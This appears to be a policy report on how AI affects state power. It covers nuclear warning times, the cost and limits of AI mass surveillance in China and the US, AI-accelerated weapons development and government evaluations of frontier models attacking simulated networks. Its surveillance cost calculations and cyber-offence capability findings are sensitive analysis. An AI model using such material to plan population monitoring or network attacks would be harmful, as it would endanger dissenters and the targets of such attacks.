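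New weapons leave less time to double-check a warning of attack. Hypersonic glide vehicles fly lower than ordinary warheads, so radar detects them later. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that, for one Russian attack on American missile silos, the president would have about two minutes to decide after radar confirmed the attack, compared with 14 for ordinary warheads. AI could save some of the time staff spend on analysis, but a president with two minutes would have little chance to question its assessment.

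AI also makes it easier to fake evidence of an attack. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, people shared an AI-generated recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, along with fake satellite pictures of destroyed airfields. A government with its own satellites could check the pictures, but perhaps not before the public demanded a response.

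These dangers grow if governments believe that AI can find their missiles, whether or not it can. Winter-Levy and Lalwani said in an interview with Rodriguez that AI could cause arms races and dangerously short response times even if deterrence holds. A leader who expects to lose every launcher in a surprise attack has a reason to fire on the first warning, when the chance of a false alarm is highest. Horowitz (2026) argues that states are less likely to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed if they are confident that they can retaliate. Wang and colleagues found that Chinese military authors wrote a great deal about using AI to combine information but paid little attention to escalation, so they may be underestimating the problem.

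Press recommends keeping a mixture of silos, submarines and mobile weapons. An attacker would have to solve several problems at once, and an attack on the mobile forces might take long enough to give warning. A government with this mixture could also risk waiting when a warning was ambiguous, because a single breakthrough in detection would be unlikely to expose all its weapons.

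## Can a state monitor its whole population with AI?

Most people are easy to find because they carry phones, send messages and walk past cameras, and they aren't trying to hide. Even in police states, their main protection was that someone had to read their letters and listen to their calls. AI can now do most of that work at a price many governments could afford. It is much less certain that AI can identify the few people planning a revolt, or that a government that reads everything will understand what its people think.

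### What the Stasi had no time to read

The best-known attempt to watch a whole population without AI was in East Germany. By 1988 its secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that managed the Stasi's files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the country's population at 16 million, so the Stasi had one staff member or informer for every 57 people.

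About 2,000 Stasi staff checked the mail. According to Germany's federal archive, the Bundesarchiv, they took letters from the sorting offices and picked out suspicious ones by address, handwriting or other outward signs. They steamed these open, copied anything interesting and tried to return the letters to the post within 12 hours. An internal Stasi thesis claimed that one reader got through about 800 letters a day in the 1970s. That would allow 36 seconds per letter in an eight-hour shift, whatever the handwriting, and the archive doubts that anyone could keep it up.

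Telephones were even harder to monitor. By the end of the 1980s the Stasi had the equipment to tap at most 4,000 domestic calls at once, but far too few people to evaluate the recordings. It also hid microphones in homes and offices, but much less often because each one took a lot of work.

By a rough calculation, the Stasi would have needed about 3.6 million listeners, 39 times its full-time staff, to hear everything that all 16 million East Germans said. A common estimate is that people speak about 16,000 words a day, which takes a little under two hours, so one listener could cover four or five people in an eight-hour shift.

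### What it would cost to read everything

Each person's 16,000 words a day come to about 21,000 language-model tokens, or 7.8 million a year. Suppose reading a million tokens costs 10 cents with a small model and $5 with one of the best models. Both prices are within the range that companies charged in 2025. The table shows what it would cost to read everything people say in a year.

| | Small model | One of the best models |
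|---|---|---|
| One person | $0.78 | $39 |
| A country of 16 million | $12 million | $620 million |
| A country of 1.4 billion | $1.1 billion | $55 billion |

A government could combine the two models by having the small one read everything and pass the most suspicious 1% to the better one. This would cost about $1.17 per person a year, or $1.6 billion for a country the size of China. Analysts estimate that China spent about 300 billion yuan ($44 billion at the 2026 exchange rate) on its first generation of surveillance infrastructure, according to The Insider's Russian summary of a Financial Times investigation.

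These figures cover only reading people's words, which the government would first have to capture. It can order phone companies to hand over calls and text messages, but it would need to break into phones to read well-encrypted messages and would need live microphones to hear conversations at home.

Software would then have to turn speech into text, which could cost more than reading the text. If a company charged 0.3 cents a minute, transcribing one person's speech for a year would cost about $117. A state that ran its own software would probably pay far less, and written messages need no transcription. Storing the text is easy because a year of one person's speech takes up only about 35 megabytes, though video takes up vastly more.

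Acting on the results may be the largest cost. The table assumes that a model reads each word once and reports almost nothing, but each report it does produce has to go to a police officer, an official or another machine that can act on it.

### A million false alarms

Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 100 million are plotting against the government. An AI system reads everyone's messages, flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 9,900 plotters and about a million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is a plotter.

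A list of suspects on which only 1% are plotters is close to useless for police who have to obey the law. If an officer needed a week to look into each person, the police would do about two years of work for every plotter they found, and 20,000 officers would need a year to get through the list. Judges would be another obstacle, because American police need probable cause to arrest someone and a 1% chance of guilt is far too low.

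As with missile warnings, a second, independent test would help. With the same error rates, it would leave 9,801 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people on the list, so nearly half would be guilty. But two systems that read the same messages will often make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a novelist who sends a friend a chapter about an assassination.

A government that rules by fear can use the list without finding out who on it is guilty. It could cancel a million passports or send police to a million homes. People are deterred from plotting by how much it raises their risk of punishment. In this example the risk rises from 1% to 99%, so the false alarms hardly weaken the threat. They may even strengthen it, because people who don't know what triggers the system will avoid anything that might.

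But if the system flagged 60% of plotters and 40% of everyone else, plotting would raise a person's risk of being flagged by only 20 percentage points, and people who expect punishment whatever they do have less reason to obey. Punishing a million innocent people may also turn some of their friends and relatives against the government. And harsh punishments are expensive, since someone has to guard the prisoners and do the jobs they used to do.

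The 99% figure is also generous. A government can't easily measure how many plotters its system misses, because it doesn't know who they are. The plotters it has caught may have been the careless ones, and a system trained on their messages could miss people who speak in code or leave their phones at home.

Ordinary discontent is much easier to find. If 10 million of the 100 million people dislike the government and say so in private, the same system would flag 9.9 million of them and wrongly flag 900,000 others, so about 92% of those flagged would be critics. AI surveillance is therefore better suited to producing the list of dissenters that Amodei fears than to catching a few conspirators.

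### Whether facial recognition reduced unrest in China

The best evidence that surveillance AI works against unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. The study combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats there between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. It identified the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought services from facial-recognition companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

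They first found that unrest led to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the countryside around it) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Based on the study's averages, this is very roughly 18 more incidents and 0.7 more contracts, in places that averaged about 1.7 such contracts a quarter. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 when they used the weather to isolate unrest unrelated to factors such as changes in the local economy.

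It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced unrest. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of prefectures could make AI look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this with the weather:

- They took 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and let a statistical program choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. The program also took into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day.
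- They used the result to score how favourable each prefecture's conditions were to unrest in each quarter.
- They checked whether favourable conditions produced less unrest in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more facial recognition.

The weather score was associated with a smaller increase in unrest where the police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of the technology, a rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI than average, the increase was 0.69, a quarter smaller. When Beraja and colleagues measured AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was more than half. Cameras without AI had no such effect, which fits the idea that there were too few people to watch the footage.

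Although the weather is random, AI purchases are not, so some other difference in the prefectures that bought more AI could explain the result. Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks did not have the same effect, so the result probably isn't due to well-run places buying more technology. Earlier unrest didn't change how people responded to the weather, and the result held when the researchers accounted for how many police a prefecture had hired.

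The main estimate just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though it passes after adjusting for differences in population. A bigger worry is that the study measures unrest by counting news reports. If police with better AI also kept more protests out of the news, unrest would seem to fall. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors consider sensitive to different degrees, so censorship probably isn't the whole explanation.

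The study also provides evidence about how many people a ruler needs. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a modest version of the automation that could make coups easier, and it happened with technology that predates current language models. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their evidence shows that facial recognition was one useful tool among many.

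### Language models in Chinese policing and censorship

Facial recognition works best when the police already know whom they want. The political scientist Minxin Pei told the Financial Times that China's older surveillance system reacts to events and is bad at guessing the intentions of people who aren't on a watch list (reported in The Decoder, *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*). Violent attacks by people the police weren't watching exposed this weakness. In 2024 the minister of public security ordered police to upgrade their equipment and move towards predicting trouble.

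New cameras from Hikvision and Huawei contain language models as well as image recognition. They can raise an alert when a crowd forms or someone enters a restricted area. An officer can also search the footage by typing "a woman wearing a red hat", so police can look for someone they know only from a witness's description. With the older system, an automatic search required a picture of the woman, according to Antena 3's *Algoritmul care te vede înainte să te miști*, a Romanian account of the same investigation.

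The upgrade is cheap because most of the cameras and cables are already in place. One local authority in Sichuan budgeted 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 AI cameras, or about $757 each. Other authorities keep their old cameras and replace only the computers that process the video. In the 12 tenders that the Financial Times examined, budgets ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. If all of China's roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts spent 10 million yuan, the total would be about 28 billion yuan, less than a tenth of what the first generation cost.

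Officers still have to respond to the alerts. If each of those 175 cameras raised two false alarms a day and an officer took 20 minutes to check each one, the checks would occupy about 15 officers full time. The police could instead ignore most alerts and search the footage after something happens. That would help them find people who had been at a protest, but it wouldn't stop the protest from starting.

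Many of the proposed systems would do more than watch the street. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes Chinese patents for AI that combines data from street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media posts and social services reports. One system would warn police as an incident develops and, if it missed one, review the recordings to learn what to look for. Patents show what companies and institutions would like to build or sell, but not whether it works. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that companies at a Beijing police fair claimed their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation", and these claims call for the same caution.

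China's courts and prisons use AI too. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025) traces its use from policing through prosecution to prison, and tests how Chinese language models censor politically sensitive pictures. According to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025), China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, so other governments may be able to buy many of these tools without developing them.

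Language is one gap in China's AI monitoring. In 2026 China brought in an Ethnic Unity Law that requires schools to teach in Mandarin and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. It also tells local governments to improve their early warning of ethnic tensions. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that AI is less able to police this law than people assume. Models they tested would still write hate speech in minority languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. They found that the state had made progress in collecting data on these languages, but this progress hadn't reached the commercial models.

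This is only indirect evidence about police systems, since a model that hasn't been trained to refuse to write hate speech may still recognise it. But it suggests that AI monitoring is weakest in some of the communities that the government most wants to watch. The state can use other methods there. Tokson writes that police in Xinjiang have photographed Uyghurs' faces at compulsory "health checks", and that checkpoints use the photographs to track them. Some Uyghurs have had to install an app that alerts the police if it finds Arabic script or verses of the Quran on their phones.

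### What American agencies can buy and search

American police use some of the same technology. Chicago and New York have networks of thousands or tens of thousands of AI cameras, according to Tokson, and officers can search the footage for a particular car or piece of clothing. Some systems also flag unusual activity, such as a car in a shop's car park after closing time.

Police in hundreds of places use facial recognition, and it has led to wrongful arrests. Large databases make such mistakes more likely. If software wrongly matches one face in 100,000, a search of 10 million photographs will produce about 100 false matches. Tokson adds that the technology has been less accurate for women and for people who are Black, East Asian or American Indian.

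In the United States, the main legal limit on monitoring is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past phone locations from a phone company. But many apps also record where a phone has been, and companies called data brokers sell those records. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought such data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for it. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to get, but the Senate did not pass it.

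Anthropic bans the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance. An opinion column in The Washington Times (2026) quotes the company's statement that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The column also reports Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal. That depends largely on what counts as surveillance, because the law may forbid an agency to tap everyone's phone but allow it to buy records that reveal much of the same information.

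A data broker's file might show that a phone was at one address at night, at a mosque on Friday afternoons and at a protest last Saturday. The file contains no name, but an agency can look up who lives at the address. An analyst could always do this for a few phones, but AI could do it for every phone in the file. Agencies have said little publicly about how much they use AI this way.

Tokson wants courts to treat AI camera networks as a danger to democracy as well as to privacy. He would let police search AI-processed video after someone reports a crime, but only for places or people obviously connected to that crime. Courts or legislatures could also limit these searches to serious crimes and forbid the software to generate its own crime reports. Police could then still search for a particular suspect, such as a woman in a red hat, without having software compile a list of a million suspects.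 These rules would do little about data the government buys unless lawmakers extended them to cover it.

American law limits what the government can do with surveillance data. Someone who is wrongly arrested can go to court, and a newspaper can report the case. These protections work less well when people never learn they were watched. For example, an agency that uses purchased data to decide whom to watch more closely may never have to defend that decision before a judge.

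### Whether surveillance misleads autocrats

A government can monitor its people and still misunderstand them. *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI could make this problem worse for autocrats. Elections, protests and a free press show democratic leaders when a policy is failing. Autocrats suppress much of this information, and a model trained on what remains will repeat the errors in it. If leaders act on the model's conclusions, their policies will produce more misleading data, and their understanding of the country can become less accurate with each round.

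Suppose people write 1,000 posts about a new policy and 300 of them are critical. Censors delete 270 of the critical posts. A model that classifies the remaining 730 will label only 4% as critical, when 30% of the original posts were.

But the government can keep the deleted posts and train its own model on all 1,000. It can also read private messages, where people speak more frankly, and watch what they do. A shopkeeper may praise the government's economic policy online, but his bank records will show whether he is moving his savings abroad. A state with this much data could know far more about its people than any earlier autocracy did.

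Some autocrats also allow criticism that is useful to them. Beraja and colleagues cite research that found Chinese censors generally did not target news of local unrest. They also cite an argument that such news helps the central government learn what local officials would rather hide. A government can tolerate complaints about a corrupt mayor while deleting calls for a change of leadership.

This reply doesn't fully solve the problem, because people change what they say when they know the state is listening. If 200 of the 300 critics never write their posts, the state can't recover their opinions by keeping deleted posts. Better surveillance could even make the data worse, since people who once complained to friends by text message may stop. Behaviour is harder to fake than speech, but it is ambiguous. The shopkeeper might be moving his money because he distrusts the government or because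 his daughter is studying in Canada.

Officials can also distort the data. A local police chief who expects to lose his job over unrest has a reason to record a protest as a traffic problem. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026), a RAND report, finds that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy beneath him. AI platforms are meant to show the central government more of what happens locally. The report calls them "a workaround, not a restructuring" and warns that they may create new vulnerabilities. Sending camera footage straight to Beijing would bypass the police chief, but any platform that relies on his reports would still contain his false records.

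Farrell and his colleagues make a stronger argument about policy than about repression. Software that matches faces in a crowd to identity photographs doesn't depend on anyone's honest opinion. A ruler could be badly wrong about why people are angry and still arrest everyone who organises a protest. But he would have trouble if his mistakes angered more people than he could arrest. The Stasi's 280,000 officers and informers did not save the East German government in 1989.

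In November 2022, protests against China's strict COVID-19 controls broke out in several cities despite camera surveillance and censorship. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether its leaders had failed to learn how unpopular the controls were, or had known and kept them anyway.

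## How much can AI speed up weapons development?

A new nuclear warhead or a quieter submarine often takes ten years or more to develop. A government can't buy one from existing commercial suppliers, as it can most of what it needs to watch its people, such as cameras and language models. AI has made parts of weapons research and design much faster but has done less for testing and production, so whole programmes have probably sped up by much less than the headline figures.

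### What AI does at each stage

A weapons programme has roughly six stages, though they overlap and engineers often have to return to earlier ones. The entries for testing, production and training describe plans and possibilities more than established practice.

| Stage | What AI can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Search for new materials and algorithms | Making a material and measuring its properties |
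| Design | Generate and compare thousands of shapes | Agreeing on what the weapon has to do |
| Simulation | Approximate slow physics calculations | Checking the approximation against real results |
| Testing | Choose the most informative tests and sort the results | Waiting for a test range and running the test |
| Production | Plan the work and spot faults as a machine makes a part | Building factories and getting parts |
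| Training | Explain a manual or play the enemy in a simulator | Practising until crews can use the weapon under fire |

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. This principle, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to weapons programmes. Suppose a programme takes ten years, three of them for design. If AI makes design *d* times faster and everything else *r* times faster, the programme takes 3/*d* + 7/*r* years. If only design speeds up, and becomes ten times faster, the programme takes 7.3 years. Even instant design would leave seven. If everything else also runs twice as fast, the total falls to 3.8 years. Doubling the speed of the other stages therefore saves 3.5 years, compared with 2.7 years from making design ten times faster.

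The US government wants far more than that. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a list of research challenges for a national programme of the same name, sets a goal of cutting the development of weapons and their components "from years to months". Finishing the ten-year programme in one year would require AI to make every stage ten times faster, including building the factory.

Amdahl's law slightly underestimates the possible speedup here, because better design can remove work from later stages. If a missile needs three year-long rounds of flight tests, and simulation catches the faults that two of the rounds would have found, the programme saves two years even though no test runs faster.

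### Aires Tide and the nuclear weapons laboratories

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models. Seven of the mission's first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, though most public descriptions emphasise science, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. A week after the launch, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that develops and builds American warheads, asked AI developers, universities and think tanks for input. NNSA (2025) listed faster development of nuclear weapons among the aims.

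The best-documented result so far is Aires Tide, an 11-foot metal cone that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, describes how the laboratories made it in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*:

- Engineers gave the requirements to a commercial frontier model running on a classified computer, which produced thousands of possible designs.
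- Simulations on El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, narrowed these down.
- The engineers and the model refined the remaining designs together, and people made the final choice.
- A 3D printer with eight lasers built the body from powdered metal, with the sections nested inside one another like Russian dolls.

The laboratories dropped Aires Tide from 32,000 feet over Utah in two tests in May 2026, and NNSA (2026) calls both successful. It reports that development was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing.

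These are the agency's own figures, and it didn't disclose in its announcement how many months the work took, which older vehicle it used for comparison, or whether the comparison includes the most of a year that an industry team spent getting the model to run on the laboratories' computer. The project also introduced AI design and 3D printing together. If printing accounted for most of the gain, a good engineer with the same printer might have achieved nearly as much without the model. The laboratories could test this by printing a vehicle that people had designed without it.

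Aires Tide is much easier to develop quickly because it isn't a weapon. If it fails, the laboratories lose some data, whereas a warhead has to work after decades in storage and must never go off by accident. War on the Rocks acknowledges that developing a warhead still takes years. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) says that even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade.

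Aires Tide may speed up weapons programmes by giving the laboratories cheaper test vehicles of their own. An ordinary test vehicle costs $1 million to $2 million, and the laboratories have to fit their tests into the armed forces' crowded schedule. With their own vehicles, they could test more often. That would shorten testing, one of the stages that faster design does not speed up.

### Research when attempts cost almost nothing

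AI may change research more than any other stage, because it makes failed attempts cost much less. In a paper written at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet give the example of codebreaking. Six mathematicians who each earn $20,000 a month might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of more than $1 million. AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. At 30 cents per attempt, the agents are better value even if each attempt is only a millionth as likely to succeed as the mathematicians' idea.

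The method works only if checking an answer is also quick and inexpensive. Much encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and a computer can check a proposed factorization almost instantly. But testing a thousand missile shapes in flight, at $1 million to $2 million a vehicle, would cost an air force $1 billion to $2 billion, so it would need to rule out nearly all of them in simulation first.

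Generous and colleagues also list scientific results that arrived decades ahead of the earlier trend. One AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, a gain that faster chips alone would not have delivered until 2045. Another system identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken researchers 160 years at their previous rate of about 2,500 a year.

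These are some of AI's greatest successes, so they are a poor guide to its average effect. Each also covers only a single step. If simulation takes up ten weeks of a design project, making it 45,000 times faster can save at most ten weeks. And before one of the 400,000 compounds could be used in tank armour, someone would still have to make it in quantity, shape it and test whether it cracks.

As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They find little reassurance in this, because a state that made such a breakthrough would keep it secret. They want the government to build a large AI centre for defence science. In *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), Los Alamos National Laboratory similarly asks for sustained investment and promises faster weapons design, experiments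 and production in return. The laboratory knows this work better than any outsider, but it would also receive much of the money.

Some researchers think AI could slow science down. Pruet and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worry that scientists will keep wrong theories for longer because AI will make good predictions from them. For a weapons programme, this matters mainly when engineers try something new. A model might accurately predict the drag on familiar missile shapes but be badly wrong about an unusual one.

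### How far simulation can replace tests

Researchers can run a slow simulation thousands of times and train an AI model to predict its results. The trained model gives an approximate answer in seconds, so designers can try many more variations and run the full simulation only on the best.

Weather forecasters can check such a model against the next day's weather, but warhead designers can't check theirs against a new nuclear explosion because the United States doesn't currently conduct explosive nuclear tests. Instead, a machine at Los Alamos takes high-speed X-ray films of mock materials as they implode, and designers compare simulations with the films and with old test records. Eight decades of these records could be a major American advantage, but much of the archive exists only as handwritten notes, printed pages and photographs. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science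 and Technology Challenges* proposes using AI to turn them into data that simulations can use.

CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes a loop in which AI helps design experiments, supercomputers carry them out as simulations, and the results train better AI. This could produce far more data than physical tests. But if the simulation is wrong about how a metal behaves under extreme pressure, every round will repeat the error and the AI will learn it, because only a physical experiment can reveal the mistake.

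AI could still reduce the number of experiments by choosing them well. Suppose engineers are uncertain about 200 quantities and can afford only five tests. A model can estimate which five would remove the most uncertainty, whereas a fixed schedule might include three that only confirm what the engineers already know. The Department of Energy hopes to reduce testing in this way because its test facilities have backlogs.

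Some tests take a long time no matter how well engineers choose them. A missile's fuel may have to stay stable in storage for 20 years. Chemists can heat a sample to age it faster, but they can't be certain that heat causes the same changes as years in storage.

### Factories, metal and plutonium

The Department of Energy's updated challenge list names large metal castings and forgings as a key bottleneck in weapons development. Foundries make castings by pouring molten metal into a mould and forgings by pressing hot metal into shape. AI could help engineers design these parts and predict flaws, but it can't add presses to a foundry that already runs day and night.

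A 3D printer can avoid some of this work because it needs no mould, but it is slower when an army wants thousands of copies. If one missile body took four days to print, a machine would make about 91 a year. American forces used about 2,000 weapons in four days in Iran. Printing 2,000 bodies in a year would take 22 machines, and each missile would still need an engine, a guidance system and explosives.

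Working with nuclear materials is slower still. The department wants to use AI to invent and test new ways of purifying plutonium in days instead of months, and to cut the time spent on planning and safety documents by more than half. It has not yet achieved either goal. AI can draft a safety analysis overnight, but experts have to check it, and workers can't safely skip radiation checks to save time. The department also complains that the handoff from warhead designers to factories is slow. AI could help by warning designers when a part will be hard to make.

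New science can also remove a supply problem. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the Haber-Bosch process, which let Germany make explosives with much less imported saltpetre. They report that researchers now use AI to look for substitutes for rare earths, metals that many weapons need. But even the Haber-Bosch process took four years to get from Fritz Haber's laboratory demonstration in 1909 to the first large plant.

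Software updates avoid most of these delays. A Ukrainian drone that steers itself into a target already carries a small computer, so its developer can improve thousands of finished drones by sending a file. Ukraine also uses so many drones that developers can learn from real attacks within days whether a new version hits more often. Russian jamming gives them a strong reason to hurry. Much of their speed probably comes from engineers talking constantly with pilots, and AI coding tools would add to it. However, an update can't give a drone a larger warhead or a longer range.

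### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The largest claims about weapons, such as Aschenbrenner's claim of a century of progress in less than a decade, depend on AI first speeding up its own development. Evidence that this is happening is mixed. METR estimated that by autumn 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic, which published an R&D Automation Index in September, found no sustained doubling of its pace. The two findings may be compatible, since METR's estimate covers only well-defined tasks and runs to the end of October, after the index was published. Both rely on Anthropic's internal data, just as OpenAI's figures on how often its agents complete research tasks rely on its own.

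A temporary doubling is very different from a feedback loop that keeps accelerating. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each new generation needs 30% more research than the last. If each generation also makes research 50% faster, the next two will take about ten and nine months. If each makes research only 20% faster, they will take about 13 and 14 months. Progress accelerates only if AI improves research faster than the problems get harder. Shortages of chips for experiments could also slow the loop, just as testing slows a weapons programme.

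Even an accelerating loop would at first produce only better software, and most weapons also need factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see reason to doubt that AI will soon speed up manufacturing enough to give a decisive advantage, because robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. They cite Ding and Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones.

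Official expectations for American science as a whole are more modest. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, expects the Genesis Mission to double the productivity of American research and development over the next decade, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE expects Genesis Mission to double R&D productivity over next decade* (2026). If productivity rose steadily, by about 7% a year, the decade would produce about 14 years' worth of research at the old rate, far less than a century's worth.

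### Turning civilian gains into weapons

The state with the best AI won't necessarily develop weapons fastest. For example, one state might have superb AI that makes design ten times faster but changes nothing else, while its rival has weaker AI but better factories and does everything twice as fast as before. The table compares the two states on the ten-year programme and on a software update that normally takes six weeks to write and two to test.

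| | Ten-year weapons programme | Eight-week software update |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI: design or writing ten times faster | 7.3 years | 2.6 weeks |
| Better factories: everything twice as fast | 5 years | 4 weeks |

A state with better AI gets new software before its rivals, but a rival with better factories still gets new missiles first. The United States and China are roughly in this position, although the United States also makes very advanced weapons and China has strong AI companies. If AI could run factories and test ranges, the leader in AI could get both software and missiles first.

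Governments also have to get the AI from the companies that make it, which American weapons laboratories have done fairly quickly. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3, released that April, was running on a classified supercomputer that the weapons laboratories share. That four-month delay would still matter if models' time horizons double every four months, but it is far shorter than government purchases normally take. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that Williams says the NNSA can no longer accept procurement cycles of five to seven years. His agency has approved its first cloud system for secret nuclear data, which should make it easier to install new models.

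Access to a model isn't enough if an organisation can't change its own practices. Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well militaries absorb it. Generous and colleagues think China has an advantage here because its AI companies work closely with the army. Wang and colleagues found less evidence of this advantage in practice, since Chinese military authors complained about missing data and poorly prepared officers.

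Williams argues that if the United States could field new nuclear weapons quickly, rivals would be discouraged from developing new ones because they would expect it to catch up. A rival might instead decide to start earlier. Generous and colleagues also favour preparing many different ways to retaliate, but admit that constant innovation could set off a destabilising arms race. The outcome would depend largely on how much each side could see of the other's work. Satellites can photograph a missile factory under construction but not a model searching for flaws in a rival's software.

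## Does AI help states more in cyber attack or in defence?

AI will probably change cyber operations sooner than most other parts of state power, because a state that finds a flaw in a rival's software can use it the same day, without a factory or a test range. The work is largely reading and writing code, which language models already do well, and a state with enough chips can run a thousand copies of a good model at once. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and finds no single answer to which side AI will help. Evidence since then suggests that attackers will gain first, mostly against badly maintained systems, and that large, well-run organisations could gain more later.

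### What states do in each other's networks

States use cyber operations to steal secrets, disrupt things like power supplies and military communications, and stop other states from doing the same. Many operations rely on a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a change that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maker doesn't know about yet, so no patch exists.

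Cyber operations have rarely had large and lasting effects. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers can't predict with confidence what an operation will do, secrecy rules hinder them, and they have too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. For example, a state with 200 experts might run 20 difficult operations at once, with ten people on each. If AI let two people do the work of ten, the state could run 100. But it still might not know whether an attack on a rival's railway computers would delay troops by an hour or a week.

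### What the tests measure

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

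By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in three. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulation, which involves equipment that controls physical machinery. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

AISI also estimates an 80% time horizon for cyber tasks, much like METR's for software. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean an almost sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every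 six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used a similar method with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

The exact doubling times are uncertain. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and it has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tasks can't show where it would start to fail. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

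The simulated networks are much easier to attack than most networks a state would care about. They have no defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender, an attacker would have only a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed, or 72% if the risk were 1% per step. A real attacker would also have to get into the network first. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but can't say how it would do against good defences.

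### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find zero-days and build working exploits for many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

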